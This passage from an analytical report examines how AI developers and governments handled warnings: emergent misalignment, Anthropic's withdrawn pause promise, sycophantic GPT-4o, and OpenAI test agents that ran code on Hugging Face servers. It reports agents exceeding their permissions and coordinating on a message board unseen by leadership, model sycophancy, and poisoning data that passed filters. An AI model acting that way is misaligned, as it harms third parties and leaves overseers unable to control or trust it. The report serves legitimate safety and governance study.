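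Evans said in an interview recorded on 30 June and 1 July that researchers had recently found some unintended misalignment in Anthropic's *helpful-only* models too (Qureshi, 2026). These models answer any request, and Anthropic, like other developers, keeps them to measure dangerous abilities. It does not release them, but its staff use them to develop the next generation of models.

By then Anthropic had known about emergent misalignment for more than a year, so it had good reason to test its helpful-only models. It had less reason to expect them to fail, because helpful-only models resemble the jailbroken models in the original experiment, which had not become broadly misaligned. Given that published evidence, this is a less clear failure of response than the timing suggests.

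### Finding surprises that nobody has listed

A developer can't write a test for a danger nobody has imagined, but it may find one by asking a model questions outside the test's original purpose. A normal evaluation of the insecure-code models would have measured how often they wrote insecure code, and the result would have matched the team's expectations. The team discovered the broader misalignment by asking about something else. Evans thinks very varied testing may also be the best available way to catch hidden misalignment, because methods for looking directly inside a model don't yet work well enough.

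Releasing a preprint quickly also mattered. Nature received the manuscript on 18 April 2025 and published it on 14 January 2026, almost 11 months after the preprint. In that time OpenAI had explained much of the effect and Anthropic had reproduced it in realistic training. When the referees asked about causes and defences, Betley and colleagues could cite answers from other researchers. They had released their data and code, and follow-up experiments needed little computing power. Soligo (2025), whose group found simpler ways to produce the effect, lists training runs that took between a few minutes and an hour on a single chip.

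Publishing the finding also gave attackers a way to corrupt a model with data that looks fairly innocent. Betley and colleagues note that OpenAI's filters had not recognised their datasets as malicious. But OpenAI could hardly have improved its filters against a problem it had not heard of, so publishing was probably the right choice.

The third advantage was spare capacity. Betley's team had money from Open Philanthropy and free computing from OpenAI, and was free to leave its plan to follow up an odd answer. The two AI companies then had staff who could take up somebody else's result within weeks. After its staff cuts, CISA was much less able to do anything similar. We can't tell from one success how much spare capacity is worth paying for, because nobody counts the odd answers that researchers followed up and found to be nothing.

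Researchers are now trying to make such results less surprising. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) posed more than 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning a given model on a particular dataset would noticeably increase a specific fault. Leading AI models did little better than guessing, although emergent misalignment had been public knowledge for well over a year. On a test set with equal numbers of yes and no answers, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5 51.0%.

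A purpose-built system reached 69.7% accuracy. It has an AI model rate how strongly and how broadly the training data encourages bad behaviour, then combines those ratings with past results. The answer was yes for only about 22% of the original test questions. If the system is right 70% of the time whether the answer is yes or no, about 60% of its alarms will be false. That may be acceptable, because a developer can check an alarm by training a small model on the same data and asking it unrelated questions.

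## Anthropic's promise to pause, and its withdrawal

Predicting that a model will be dangerous is useful only if its developer acts on the prediction. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in which it promised in advance to pause if it could not make its models safe enough in time. No AI company had published a safety framework before, and 11 others have since done so, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review by Williams and Freund for GovAI, which studies AI governance. Anthropic withdrew the promise in February 2026, after 29 months, without ever having had to carry it out.

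### The 2023 design

The RSP was built on if-then commitments. If a model reached a capability threshold, such as being able to help somebody make biological weapons, Anthropic had to protect it with a stricter set of safeguards, called an *AI Safety Level* (ASL). ASL-2 covered the models of the time. ASL-3 added stronger protection against misuse and against theft of a model's *weights*, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy. Anthropic (2026) explained that it had left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it was hard to specify safeguards for models several generations away.

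Anthropic promised to stop developing and releasing models that needed stricter safeguards if those safeguards were not ready. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the whole policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection. The pause was meant for cases where the response time is longer than the lead time. A developer in that position can't finish the safeguards before the danger arrives, but it can delay the danger by pausing work on the model that would create it.

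Anthropic also hoped that other companies would copy the policy. It expected that no company could manage the safeguards for the highest levels alone, and hoped that governments would be helping by the time those safeguards were needed.

### The forecast in the test schedule

The promise depended on Anthropic noticing that a model was approaching a threshold before the model crossed it. Under the original policy, Anthropic had to repeat its tests whenever *effective compute* (the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms) had grown fourfold, or after three months of other improvements. The tests were also supposed to leave a buffer, so that a model that passed would remain below the threshold even if effective compute grew sixfold.

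This schedule was an implicit forecast of how fast capability could grow. If effective compute takes *b* months to grow sixfold, and the next test comes after *t* months, a model that only just passes one test leaves this much time between the next test and the threshold:

lead time = b − t

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives an example in which effective compute grows ninefold a year. At that rate, sixfold growth takes 9.8 months, so tests every three months leave 6.8 months to prepare. If progress doubles in speed, to 81-fold a year, sixfold growth takes 4.9 months, leaving 1.9 months to prepare. The schedule was therefore safe only if Anthropic had guessed the speed of progress about right and ability rose smoothly enough for a sixfold buffer to be useful.

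Anthropic found that it could not support this forecast. In its October 2024 review of the policy's first year, it reported that one round of tests had finished three days late, a delay that hardly mattered. More seriously, it reported that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer, and that its methods could not predict such a buffer with confidence. Without an established buffer, nobody could say how soon after a passed test a model might cross the threshold.

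Anthropic responded by relaxing both rules. It replaced the buffer with informal estimates and extended the three-month deadline to six months, because the shorter one had pushed its teams to run frequent tests instead of better ones. That complaint is reasonable, but in the ninefold example the longer deadline cuts the lead time from 6.8 months to 3.8. In the same revision, Anthropic decided that a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own would lead to more tests and faster preparation but would no longer automatically require ASL-3.

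Later evidence suggests that the worry about noticing too late was justified. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of a prospectus that Anthropic filed for investors in the autumn of 2026. In October the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its own progress until afterwards. A week later it added that this had already happened.

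### ASL-3 in May 2025

The biology threshold was the first to put the policy under real pressure. By May 2025, Anthropic's newest models knew enough biology to pass most quick tests, so the company could no longer make a good case that their biological risk was low. But passing those tests did not show that the models were dangerous either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, presumably the one run by Active Site, but in February 2026 it still found the evidence ambiguous. It complained that such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time the studies finish.

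Anthropic activated ASL-3 for the relevant models that month without waiting for proof. It used software to screen prompts and answers for material on chemical and biological weapons, controlled which trusted users could get exemptions, paid outsiders to look for *jailbreaks* (prompts that get around the restrictions), and tightened the security of the models' weights.

Anthropic described the cost to its operations as "reasonable" but gave no figure. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the screening needed help from many departments with other priorities, and that staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked. Karnofsky is unsure whether this protection was worth so much effort, but believes Anthropic would not have achieved it without something like the RSP. Karnofsky has an interest in saying the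 policy worked, though the admission of doubt makes the claim more credible.

From 14 May 2025, Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders or insiders working under pressure from a foreign state. Until then, it had excluded only insiders who were both. Anthropic reasoned that people seeking help with a weapon were more likely to use a jailbreak than a stolen model. This is plausible, but the change deserves some suspicion because a company unable to meet its own standard would have made the same one.

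Even so, the ASL-3 activation is the best evidence that the policy worked. Although the warning was unclear, Anthropic acted as if the threshold had been crossed and put the safeguards in place, two months before OpenAI did much the same with ChatGPT agent. Anthropic did not need to pause, because it had been preparing the safeguards since at least October 2024 and they were ready.

### What changed in version 3.0

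By early 2026, Anthropic's models were approaching a harder threshold, this one for AI research and development (R&D). A model would cross it if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The company would then have to make a documented case that it had dealt with the risks of a model pursuing misaligned goals. On 10 February, it judged that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, was still below the threshold. But it admitted that confidently ruling out that a model had crossed it was becoming "increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective judgements than it liked.

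Two weeks later Anthropic abolished that threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) kept only a much higher one, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year. Anthropic had already done some of the work the old threshold would have required by publishing a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. But it removed the requirement just as it was becoming hard to show that the requirement did not apply.

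The rest of the policy changed as well:

- **The pause.** Anthropic dropped the general undertaking. It still promises to delay a model above the new R&D threshold if it has a clear lead over every competitor, or if all its competitors at that level can show that their own models are safe. That leaves out a close race against a careless rival, which is the situation the company says it is preparing for.
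- **Costly safeguards.** Protecting weights from state-backed thieves became a recommendation to the whole industry, which Anthropic "cannot commit to following" alone. It promised to maintain ASL-3.
- **Risk Reports.** Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish an assessment of the overall danger from its models, including some that it uses only internally. It must get an outside review only if a report covers a model above the R&D threshold and leaves out important information.
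- **The Roadmap.** Anthropic must publish safety goals and report on its progress, but the goals are not "hard commitments".

Version 3.0 also no longer mentioned cyber operations. Anthropic had never made them a formal category but had been assessing whether to do so. It gave no reason for dropping them, and Williams and Freund guess that it had come to think hacking was unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Six weeks later, the company announced Claude Mythos and withheld it from the public because of its hacking ability. Its biggest safety decision of the spring therefore concerned a danger for which its policy had no threshold, and version 3.4 still had none.

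The Roadmap has led to some real progress. In February Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks for its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. But Anthropic chose the goal partly because it thought it could achieve it, whereas the old policy started from what would make a model safe, whether or not Anthropic could do it.

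### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic mainly argued that a pause by one company would not stop the others. The least careful developers would then set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. It also blamed unclear test results and an American government more interested in competitiveness than safety. It cited the research organisation RAND as saying that stopping the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" for a company.

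The cost-loss rule shows why another argument, about honesty, is a good one. Suppose the tests leave a 10% chance that a model is over a threshold, and wrongly treating it as safe would cause a loss of 100. If the safeguards cost 2, they are worth having at any probability above 2%, so the company declares the threshold crossed. If declaring it means a pause that costs 30, the break-even point is 30%, and the same test result favours carrying on. Under the old policy, Anthropic could not admit that a model might be over the threshold and also argue that a pause was not worth it, so the easiest way to avoid the pause was to conclude that the model was still below the threshold.

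This also explains why ASL-3 worked and the higher levels did not. Anthropic could be cautious about an ambiguous result in May 2025 because caution required fairly little sacrifice.

Karnofsky adds a forecast that weakens the case for dropping the pause. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that their models would reach the next levels within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the safeguards ready by then unless the company paused, perhaps for years, or slowed down enough to have the same effect. The pause was meant for cases like this, where the response time is longer than the lead time. Anthropic withdrew the promise when its own forecast suggested that it would soon have to pause.

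Karnofsky answers that pausing alone would have made Anthropic look alarmist and encouraged its rivals. He may be right, but competition from rivals was just as easy to foresee in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise.

### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Anthropic's defenders point out that the promise was never absolute. A footnote in the first version allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, made this exception much broader by letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protection. Karnofsky adds that the company could always revise the policy, but concedes that people could easily get the impression it was binding.

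Critics say Anthropic employees repeatedly told them the policy was binding. Williams and Freund agree that the company gave this impression and did not correct it.

The escape clause is a weak defence, because Anthropic did not use it. To use it, the company would have had to conclude that a particular competitor was passing a threshold without proper safeguards. It had also promised to invest heavily in persuading the US government to act in that case. It avoided both requirements by rewriting the policy. Anthropic broke no rule, since it followed the procedure for changing the policy and no model had been declared over a threshold that called for a pause. But people who had relied on the pause had good reason to feel misled, and a company's promise to stop gives little assurance if the company can cancel it when stopping starts to look likely.

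Williams and Freund were at first "rather negative" about version 3.0 but became more positive. They had always doubted that Anthropic would really pause, so they saw less of a loss than others did. They prefer an honest policy to one the company would not follow, and they value the Risk Reports, especially for models the public can't use. But they worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the extra openness, and that Anthropic will mostly be assessing itself. They also note that Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum number of safety staff, and that its argument about rivals should lead it to push harder for regulation.

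Their preference for honesty is convincing as a comparison between two policies in February 2026, but it doesn't excuse Anthropic for letting people believe in the stronger promise until then.

### Four more versions in five months

Anthropic revised the policy four times between April and July 2026. On 2 December, Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as the current one.

| Version | Date | Main changes |
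|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 2 April | The R&D threshold refers to the speed of AI progress, not to researchers' productivity. Anthropic may pause even when the policy does not require it. |
| 3.2 | 29 April | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, can ask for outside reviews and must approve the reviewers. |
| 3.3 | 26 May | For new kinds of biological or chemical weapon, a model must be able to replace scarce world-class specialists, not just help an expert team significantly. |
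| 3.4 | 8 July | The R&D threshold is not crossed if AI speeds up research but overall progress is steady or slowing. At least 200 employees, instead of all regular staff, see the complete Risk Reports. |

Anthropic described the changes in version 3.1 as mostly clarifications, and version 3.2 improved outside oversight. But the changes to the thresholds mostly made them harder to cross. Doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the speed of progress, for example, so the interpretation Anthropic chose in April, which requires doubled progress, is harder to meet. Anthropic may have been right each time. It says that the R&D threshold is meant to capture the start of AI rapidly improving itself, and that this has been difficult to define. Still, outsiders cannot rely much on a threshold that Anthropic redefined twice in four months while approaching it.

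Version 3.4 also includes a softer form of the old promise. Anthropic would "strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer, even in cases the policy does not cover.

### The threshold met in November 2026

The question of whether Anthropic had crossed the R&D threshold arose sooner than the revisions might suggest. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) estimated that the company's progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two, the level that counts as crossing, according to Zinner. METR, which had access to the unredacted version, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR calculated that Anthropic's private figures implied a factor of 1.97, which no measurement of this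 kind is precise enough to distinguish from 2. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed.

METR published its review on 5 November. On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold and had based this judgment on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

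This supports Anthropic's argument about honesty. Once a declaration no longer meant a pause, the company made one based on a forecast, without waiting for proof. But the declaration may have other explanations. METR had just said publicly that the models might have crossed the threshold, and a company can be sued for leaving a known risk out of a prospectus. Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's website. Outsiders can't check the forecast, because Anthropic had METR leave out its predictions for future models to avoid helping other developers.

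Under version 3.4, meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to ambitious security research, detailed records of its internal AI development, systematic tests of its models' behaviour and outside review of its reports. It requires a pause only if the company has a clear lead or its competitors are demonstrably safe. With OpenAI close behind, neither seems likely.

Anthropic slowed down anyway. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by its chief executive, had called for slower progress so that safety work could keep up. On 30 November the company disclosed that it had paused the general release of new advanced models for the same reason, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). It had also delayed some training, according to the headline of *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails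 in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). That essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), still calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but proposes laws to limit how fast it proceeds. One proposal is a compulsory pause of 60 to 90 days after a company trains a new frontier model, according to *Глава Anthropic предложил меры по сдерживанию темпов развития ИИ* (RBC, 2026).

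The November pause is a response to a warning, and it weakens the claim that Anthropic would never slow down unless its rivals did. But pausing general release does little about the danger that the R&D threshold is meant to address, which comes from models the company uses internally to build their successors. The training delay is more relevant to that danger.

Anthropic removed a safeguard it had expected to need when it withdrew its 2023 promise to pause. The withdrawal is not yet a response failure, because the catastrophe the promise was meant to prevent has not happened. Under the old policy, a pause would have ended when the required safeguards were in place. Anthropic chose the current pause freely, and version 3.4 of the policy does not determine when it may end.

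## How organisations lose warnings they have received

Four of the seven cases involve a response failure by somebody, and only emergent misalignment is purely a failure of foresight.

| Case | Forecast or warning | Who received it | Lead time | Response | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's test agents | Agents seen online, late May 2026; alerts on 27 June and 5 July | An internal team, then on-call staff and responders | 46, 14 and 6 days | Staff let the run continue, later repaired the system and restarted the tests | Response failure; foresight failure about the scale |
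| Flattering GPT-4o update | Published tests for sycophancy, October 2023 | OpenAI staff, who had discussed the risk | 18 months | No sycophancy test before release; rollback began after three days | Response failure |
| Sexualised deepfakes | Testimony to Congress, June 2019; study for the European Parliament, July 2021 | Both legislatures | More than four years and more than two years before the school cases of October 2023 | US federal crime, May 2025; EU ban, December 2026 | Response failure, after a foresight failure about the first videos |
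| AI hacking | British forecast, May 2025: fully automated advanced attacks unlikely up to 2027 | The public, including governments | 11 months before Claude Mythos | The US cut its cyber agency; Anthropic improvised a repair programme | Timing error by the forecasters; response failure by the US government |
| Biological risk | Forecast made months before April 2025: AI matches the best virologists after 2030 | Biosecurity researchers | None, because AI had already matched them | OpenAI added safeguards in July 2025; US screening rules came 15 months late | Timing error; no response failure yet |
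| Emergent misalignment | None before February 2025 | Nobody | None | Researchers explained much of it within four months | Foresight failure |
| Anthropic's promise to pause | Anthropic's own forecast, early 2026: next danger levels possible within two years | Its leaders | Up to two years | Anthropic withdrew the promise, then paused general releases in November 2026 | Undecided, because the harm has not occurred |

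The case for calling AI hacking a response failure is the weakest of the four, because Mythos was a new capability and not a disaster. In the GPT-4o case, the staff who discussed sycophancy may have had no say over releases. If so, the warning never reached anyone who could act on it. Whether deepfakes count as a response failure depends on which wave of harm is treated as the event, because there was no lead time before the first videos. OpenAI's failure over its test agents is fairly certain from 5 July but only probable before that.

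Finding four response failures and one pure foresight failure is also poor evidence that response failures are more common. Ignored warnings leave behind emails and angry witnesses, which make response failures easier to find and write about.

### Which problems reach the people who decide

*Towards an Attention-Based View of the Firm* (Ocasio, 1997) starts from the fact that people can think about only a few things at once. What managers do depends on what they are attending to, which depends on the situation they are in. The organisation's rules, resources and relationships largely determine that situation by settling who attends which meeting and what is on the agenda.

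Ocasio takes some of the evidence from experiments on littering by the psychologist Robert Cialdini and colleagues. People littered less in a place with a single piece of rubbish than in a clean one, apparently because the lone piece reminded them of the rule against littering, which they already knew.

In this theory, attention covers both *issues* (the kinds of problem an organisation recognises) and *answers* (the actions it has available). An organisation can therefore lose a warning by classifying it under the wrong issue, which leads to the wrong answer. The EU's AI Act treated deepfakes mainly as a transparency problem, for which the obvious answer is a label. If its drafters had treated them as sexual abuse, a ban would have been the more natural answer. OpenAI's responders similarly classified the agents' takeover of an internal service as a security issue, although OpenAI later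 concluded that the intrusion was just as much an alignment failure.

Research since 1997 supports the general idea. *Research Frontiers on the Attention-Based View of the Firm* (Joseph et al., 2024) lists as established that the attention of chief executives and top managers affects how firms adapt, and that formal structure and communication channels together shape firms' strategic agendas. But Ocasio, Laamanen and Vaara concede in *Communication and Attention Dynamics* that the theory has had trouble explaining strategic change, because it treated channels as "pipes and prisms" that only carry or bend information. People also use communication to change what the organisation regards as an issue. Members of the European Parliament did this in early 2026, when they added the deepfake ban to a bill meant mostly to simplify the AI Act.

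The theory is easy to abuse in hindsight, because one can always say that an organisation did nothing because it wasn't paying attention. Supporting that explanation requires separate evidence of what people were attending to, such as agendas, minutes or replies to emails.

### How a danger sign becomes normal

On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped past the O-rings, rubber seals in the joints of the booster rockets. NASA had known for years that the gas was eroding these seals.

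The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the Challenger accident as a likely case of misconduct. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, the official report had given her the impression of "amoral, calculating managers". She changed her mind when the original documents showed that people had consistently followed NASA's procedures. She called the process *normalisation of deviance*, in which people gradually accept departures from a standard as normal.

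The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes the same process in NASA's second shuttle disaster. Foam from the fuel tank hit Columbia's wing during launch in January 2003, and the shuttle broke up on its return. The original design did not allow for eroded seals or foam strikes. After the first incident of each kind, engineers analysed the damage and concluded that the shuttle could tolerate it. They treated later incidents as evidence that the shuttle was behaving as predicted, and they accepted more damage each time a worse incident did no serious harm. NASA accordingly lowered the official risk rating of the booster joint and, a month before the Challenger launch, closed the problem in its tracking system.

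Safe landings were weaker evidence of the shuttle's safety than they must have seemed. Challenger was lost on the programme's 25th flight, after 24 safe ones. If every flight had a 1 in 30 chance of disaster, there would still be a 44% chance of 24 safe flights in a row.

OpenAI's handling of its test agents looks like a much faster version of this. By early July 2026 the staff had seen several breaches that did no known harm to anyone outside, and they made a repair and restarted the tests. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, NASA's engineers also made a series of small repairs without understanding why the foam and the seals kept failing. The comparison is limited, because NASA's slide took years and the agency left a long record of its reasoning, whereas one can only infer that OpenAI's on-call staff had come to see the agents' behaviour as normal.

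NASA's senior managers had a formal review before each launch at which they could have intervened. Vaughan's *System Effects* attributes their failure to do so to *structural secrecy*, in which an organisation's structure and its leaders' dependence on other people's information hide the seriousness of a problem from those responsible for oversight, even when nobody conceals anything. Everyone at NASA knew about the O-rings and the foam, but senior managers relied on the project teams' judgement that both were safe.

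Summarising makes this worse. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers presented an analysis of the foam strike and described it as incomplete and uncertain. A manager then condensed it into a short spoken briefing for the team running the mission and left out the uncertainties. Something similar may explain why OpenAI's leaders had not heard of the agents' message board when the tests resumed.

### Too many alarms

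*Alarm fatigue* is a term from hospitals, where bedside monitors go off so often without good reason that staff respond more slowly or stop responding. It differs from normalisation, in which people examine each sign and decide that it is acceptable, because staff with alarm fatigue may not check the alarm at all.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that foam strikes on the shuttle happened so often that NASA came to treat them as routine, and that the agency's systems for reporting problems were either overloaded or underused.

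The clearest AI example is the open-source maintainers who asked Anthropic to slow down its reports of software flaws. Claude had rated 91.5% of one set of flaws as serious, but maintainers judged only 51.3% of the set to be serious. If a maintainer had time to fix ten flaws, ten picked at random would include about 5.1 serious ones on average, and ten picked from those Claude rated serious would include at most 5.6. The rating was therefore almost useless for deciding what to fix first, even though about half of the flaws were serious.

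Alert fatigue is a less convincing explanation for what happened at OpenAI on 27 June, because the responders investigated the alert and traced it to the right test. Earlier false alarms, if they had any effect, probably influenced how the responders judged what they had found.

### Warnings that belong to nobody

NASA required every responsible party to sign off on a launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that this requirement in effect made no one accountable. It also found that one person sometimes held several safety jobs, in one case at least three, so the list of posts overstated the size of the safety staff.

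A warning can also have too many recipients. The August 2025 letter that predicted Grok's deepfakes went to dozens of state and federal offices. If each of 50 offices has an independent 5% chance of acting, the chance that at least one acts is 92%. If each office's chance drops to 1% because it thinks another is better placed to act, the chance that at least one acts drops to 39%. Such deference may explain the lack of visible action before the scandal, but none of the offices has given its reasons.

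Engineers who worried about Columbia's wing wanted the Defense Department to photograph the shuttle in orbit, but they could not find anyone to take up their request. Managers cancelled the first request because it had not gone through the proper channels, then asked the engineers to demonstrate a "mandatory need" for the pictures without telling them how. OpenAI's promise of clearer rules on who may stop a test run addresses this kind of confusion, but it would not help with a warning that everyone has come to regard as normal.

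### When numbers outweigh judgement

The night before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, advised against launching in the cold. They had too little data to prove the danger. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, later said he could not quantify it but knew the cold was "away from goodness". According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, managers reversed the usual burden of proof by asking engineers to show that the launch was unsafe. The engineers worried about Columbia were in a worse position, because only the photographs they were requesting could provide the proof managers wanted.

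OpenAI's expert testers were in much the same position in April 2025, when they had only a feeling about the GPT-4o update and its numbers were good. OpenAI describes the choice as whether to withhold the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". That wording suggests that launching was the default and testers had to justify stopping it. OpenAI had also used its tests for some kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, mostly to track progress rather than to block launches.

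The mistake is to treat a risk nobody has measured as if it had been measured at zero. OpenAI's promise after the rollback to let "qualitative signals" block a launch at least allows an unmeasured concern to count. This is not a reason to trust intuition over measurement, since expert testers can also be wrong, and later measurements helped stop GPT-6.1 Astra.

### Does a visible incident restore attention?

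In the 1990s, the political scientist Thomas Birkland studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents as *focusing events*, which are sudden, fairly rare events that cause harm or reveal the possibility of greater harm, and that the public and policymakers learn about at almost the same time. He found that they can push a neglected problem onto the political agenda, but that the result depends heavily on whether an organised group is ready to use the opportunity. The Exxon Valdez oil spill of March 1989 ended a long deadlock in Congress, which passed the Oil Pollution Act 17 months later. The Grok scandal fits the pattern well, because campaigners had wanted a ban for years and a suitable EU bill was already under discussion.

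People who work on AI safety have a similar idea, which they call a *warning shot*. This is an AI failure that falls short of catastrophe but is alarming enough to make governments act. Some early writers doubted that there would be any, since a dangerous AI might show no sign of trouble until it was too powerful to stop. Others now think partial failures are likely, because today's models are very good at some things and bad at others, and an AI might well attempt something it could not carry through. These writers want governments to decide in advance how to respond.

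Sceptics reply that a warning shot has to meet many conditions to be effective. People must feel its effects and blame AI for them, it must come early enough, and it must turn opinion against reckless development instead of towards buying more AI for defence. An event with an independent 80% chance of meeting each of seven such conditions would meet all seven only 21% of the time. The true chance is probably higher, since the conditions tend to occur together and an event may not need to meet all of them. But Covid-19 killed many millions of people, and governments have done surprisingly little since to prepare for another pandemic.

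The Hugging Face intrusion is the best test so far. It was sudden, and OpenAI said that its AI was responsible. The damage was real but hard for the public to see. According to Constantin, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that they got into systems belonging to other outsiders, including a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs. No one has reported that ordinary people lost electricity or money as a result.

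It certainly got politicians' attention:

- By 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, a "kill switch" bill had appeared in the House of Representatives. It would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, according to Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*.
- In September, Republican senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation, as Axios reported. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) describes separate demands for information from members of both parties.
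- On 29 September, a group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. It asked the court to bar OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, and did not ask for damages.
- Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing the next day. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear.

Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that Hawley argued for making developers pay for damage their systems cause, but senators disagreed about whether slowing AI down would give China the lead. They had no agreed answer ready, and Birkland's work suggests checking for that condition first. By 24 November, Axios still saw "no mechanism or urgency" to bring the right people together.

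Four months after the intrusion, it is too early to call it a failed warning shot, since the oil-spill law took 17 months. The companies moved faster. OpenAI changed its rules for stopping tests within weeks, and both OpenAI and Anthropic later held back models. The intrusion probably influenced those decisions, but poor test results and Anthropic's own forecasts also contributed.

Keeping an organisation's attention on a warning may be harder than getting it. After Challenger, NASA set up a new safety office, kept better records of anomalies and promised to put safety ahead of the schedule. Seventeen years and 87 successful missions later, it lost Columbia for much the same organisational reasons. Vaughan doubts that the usual explanation, that people forget and old habits return, fully accounts for this. The safety office never got the direct authority that investigators had recommended.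 Safety staff at NASA's centres still got their funding from the activities they were meant to oversee, and later budget decisions by the White House and Congress undid other improvements. A new safety team at an AI company would have the same weakness if the managers responsible for launches controlled its budget.

### Warnings that people understood and still did not act on

Ocasio proposed attention as an explanation for decisions, an alternative to theories such as game theory, in which decision-makers choose what serves their interests. If a warning was lost through inattention, putting it clearly in front of the right person should have changed the decision. But if that person had already read and understood it, delivering it better would have made little difference.

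Limited attention explains part of the Hugging Face case well, because leaders did not know about the message board. It also helps explain why OpenAI's research on related problems had not led to a sycophancy test by April 2025. It accounts for some of the delay over deepfakes, because legislators were thinking mainly about elections and labels.

Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause is the clearest counterexample, because more attention could hardly have helped. Its leaders made the forecast themselves, discussed what it meant and published their reasons for changing the policy. xAI is a similar case, though the evidence is less direct, since its earlier limit on real photographs only suggests that its staff understood the danger. OpenAI is another, as two employees said that executives put the release schedule ahead of better monitoring.

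The launch of the GPT-4o update lies somewhere in between, because OpenAI weighed its testers' unease without knowing that the problem was sycophancy.

The evidence on the US government's response to AI hacking is mixed. Some officials may have disbelieved the warnings, and others may never have heard them. The late DNA-screening rules are also hard to classify. The White House recognised the problem and set the deadline itself, but nobody has publicly explained why agencies missed it. Neither disbelief nor a lost warning explains the case of emergent misalignment, because there was no warning.

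The two explanations also overlap, because leaders decide what their organisation will pay attention to. A company that wants fast launches may never fund a test that could give it a reason to stop a launch. Its managers can then truthfully say that nobody told them. Vaughan's work on Challenger suggests that they may not have planned this, because schedule pressure can change what seems reasonable to people who sincerely believe they are being careful.

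In November 2026 Axios reported "shockingly wide agreement" about the dangers of AI among the hundreds of people building or regulating it that it had spoken to. It also reported that most leading companies would gladly slow down a bit if their rivals did. If that is right, these companies have already received the warning, and another will not remove their reason for carrying on, which is that their rivals have not slowed down.

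## Why delay often pays

Some leaders understand a warning and still benefit from waiting, even though acting would be better for everyone else. Politicians are the best-documented example, because election results show how voters treat them.

### What voters reward

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, asked whether American voters reward presidents for spending before a natural disaster or only afterwards. They combined county records of federal spending on relief and preparedness with data on disaster damage and the results of presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They looked at changes within each county so that lasting differences between counties, such as a hurricane-prone coast or a Republican tradition, would not distort the result.

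Healy and Malhotra found that the president's party gained votes where disaster relief spending went up. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote, even though they estimated that each dollar prevented about $15 of later damage.

The estimate of $15 saved per dollar spent on preparedness may be too high, because counties that get preparedness money may also be more careful in other ways. The National Institute of Building Sciences added up the losses avoided through federal grants and estimated savings of about $4 per dollar in 2005 and $6 in 2019. Even $4 is an excellent return for the public, but much of it comes too late to help the president who spends the money. If $15 of savings arrives evenly over 30 years, only $1 of it arrives during a president's last two years in office.

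Voters may have good reasons to reward disaster relief more than preparation. They can see a relief cheque but not a flood that was prevented, and they have no easy way to tell useful preparation from waste. The problem is probably worse for AI, because most voters have lived through a bad storm but few have noticed an AI disaster.

### Who pays, and who gets the blame

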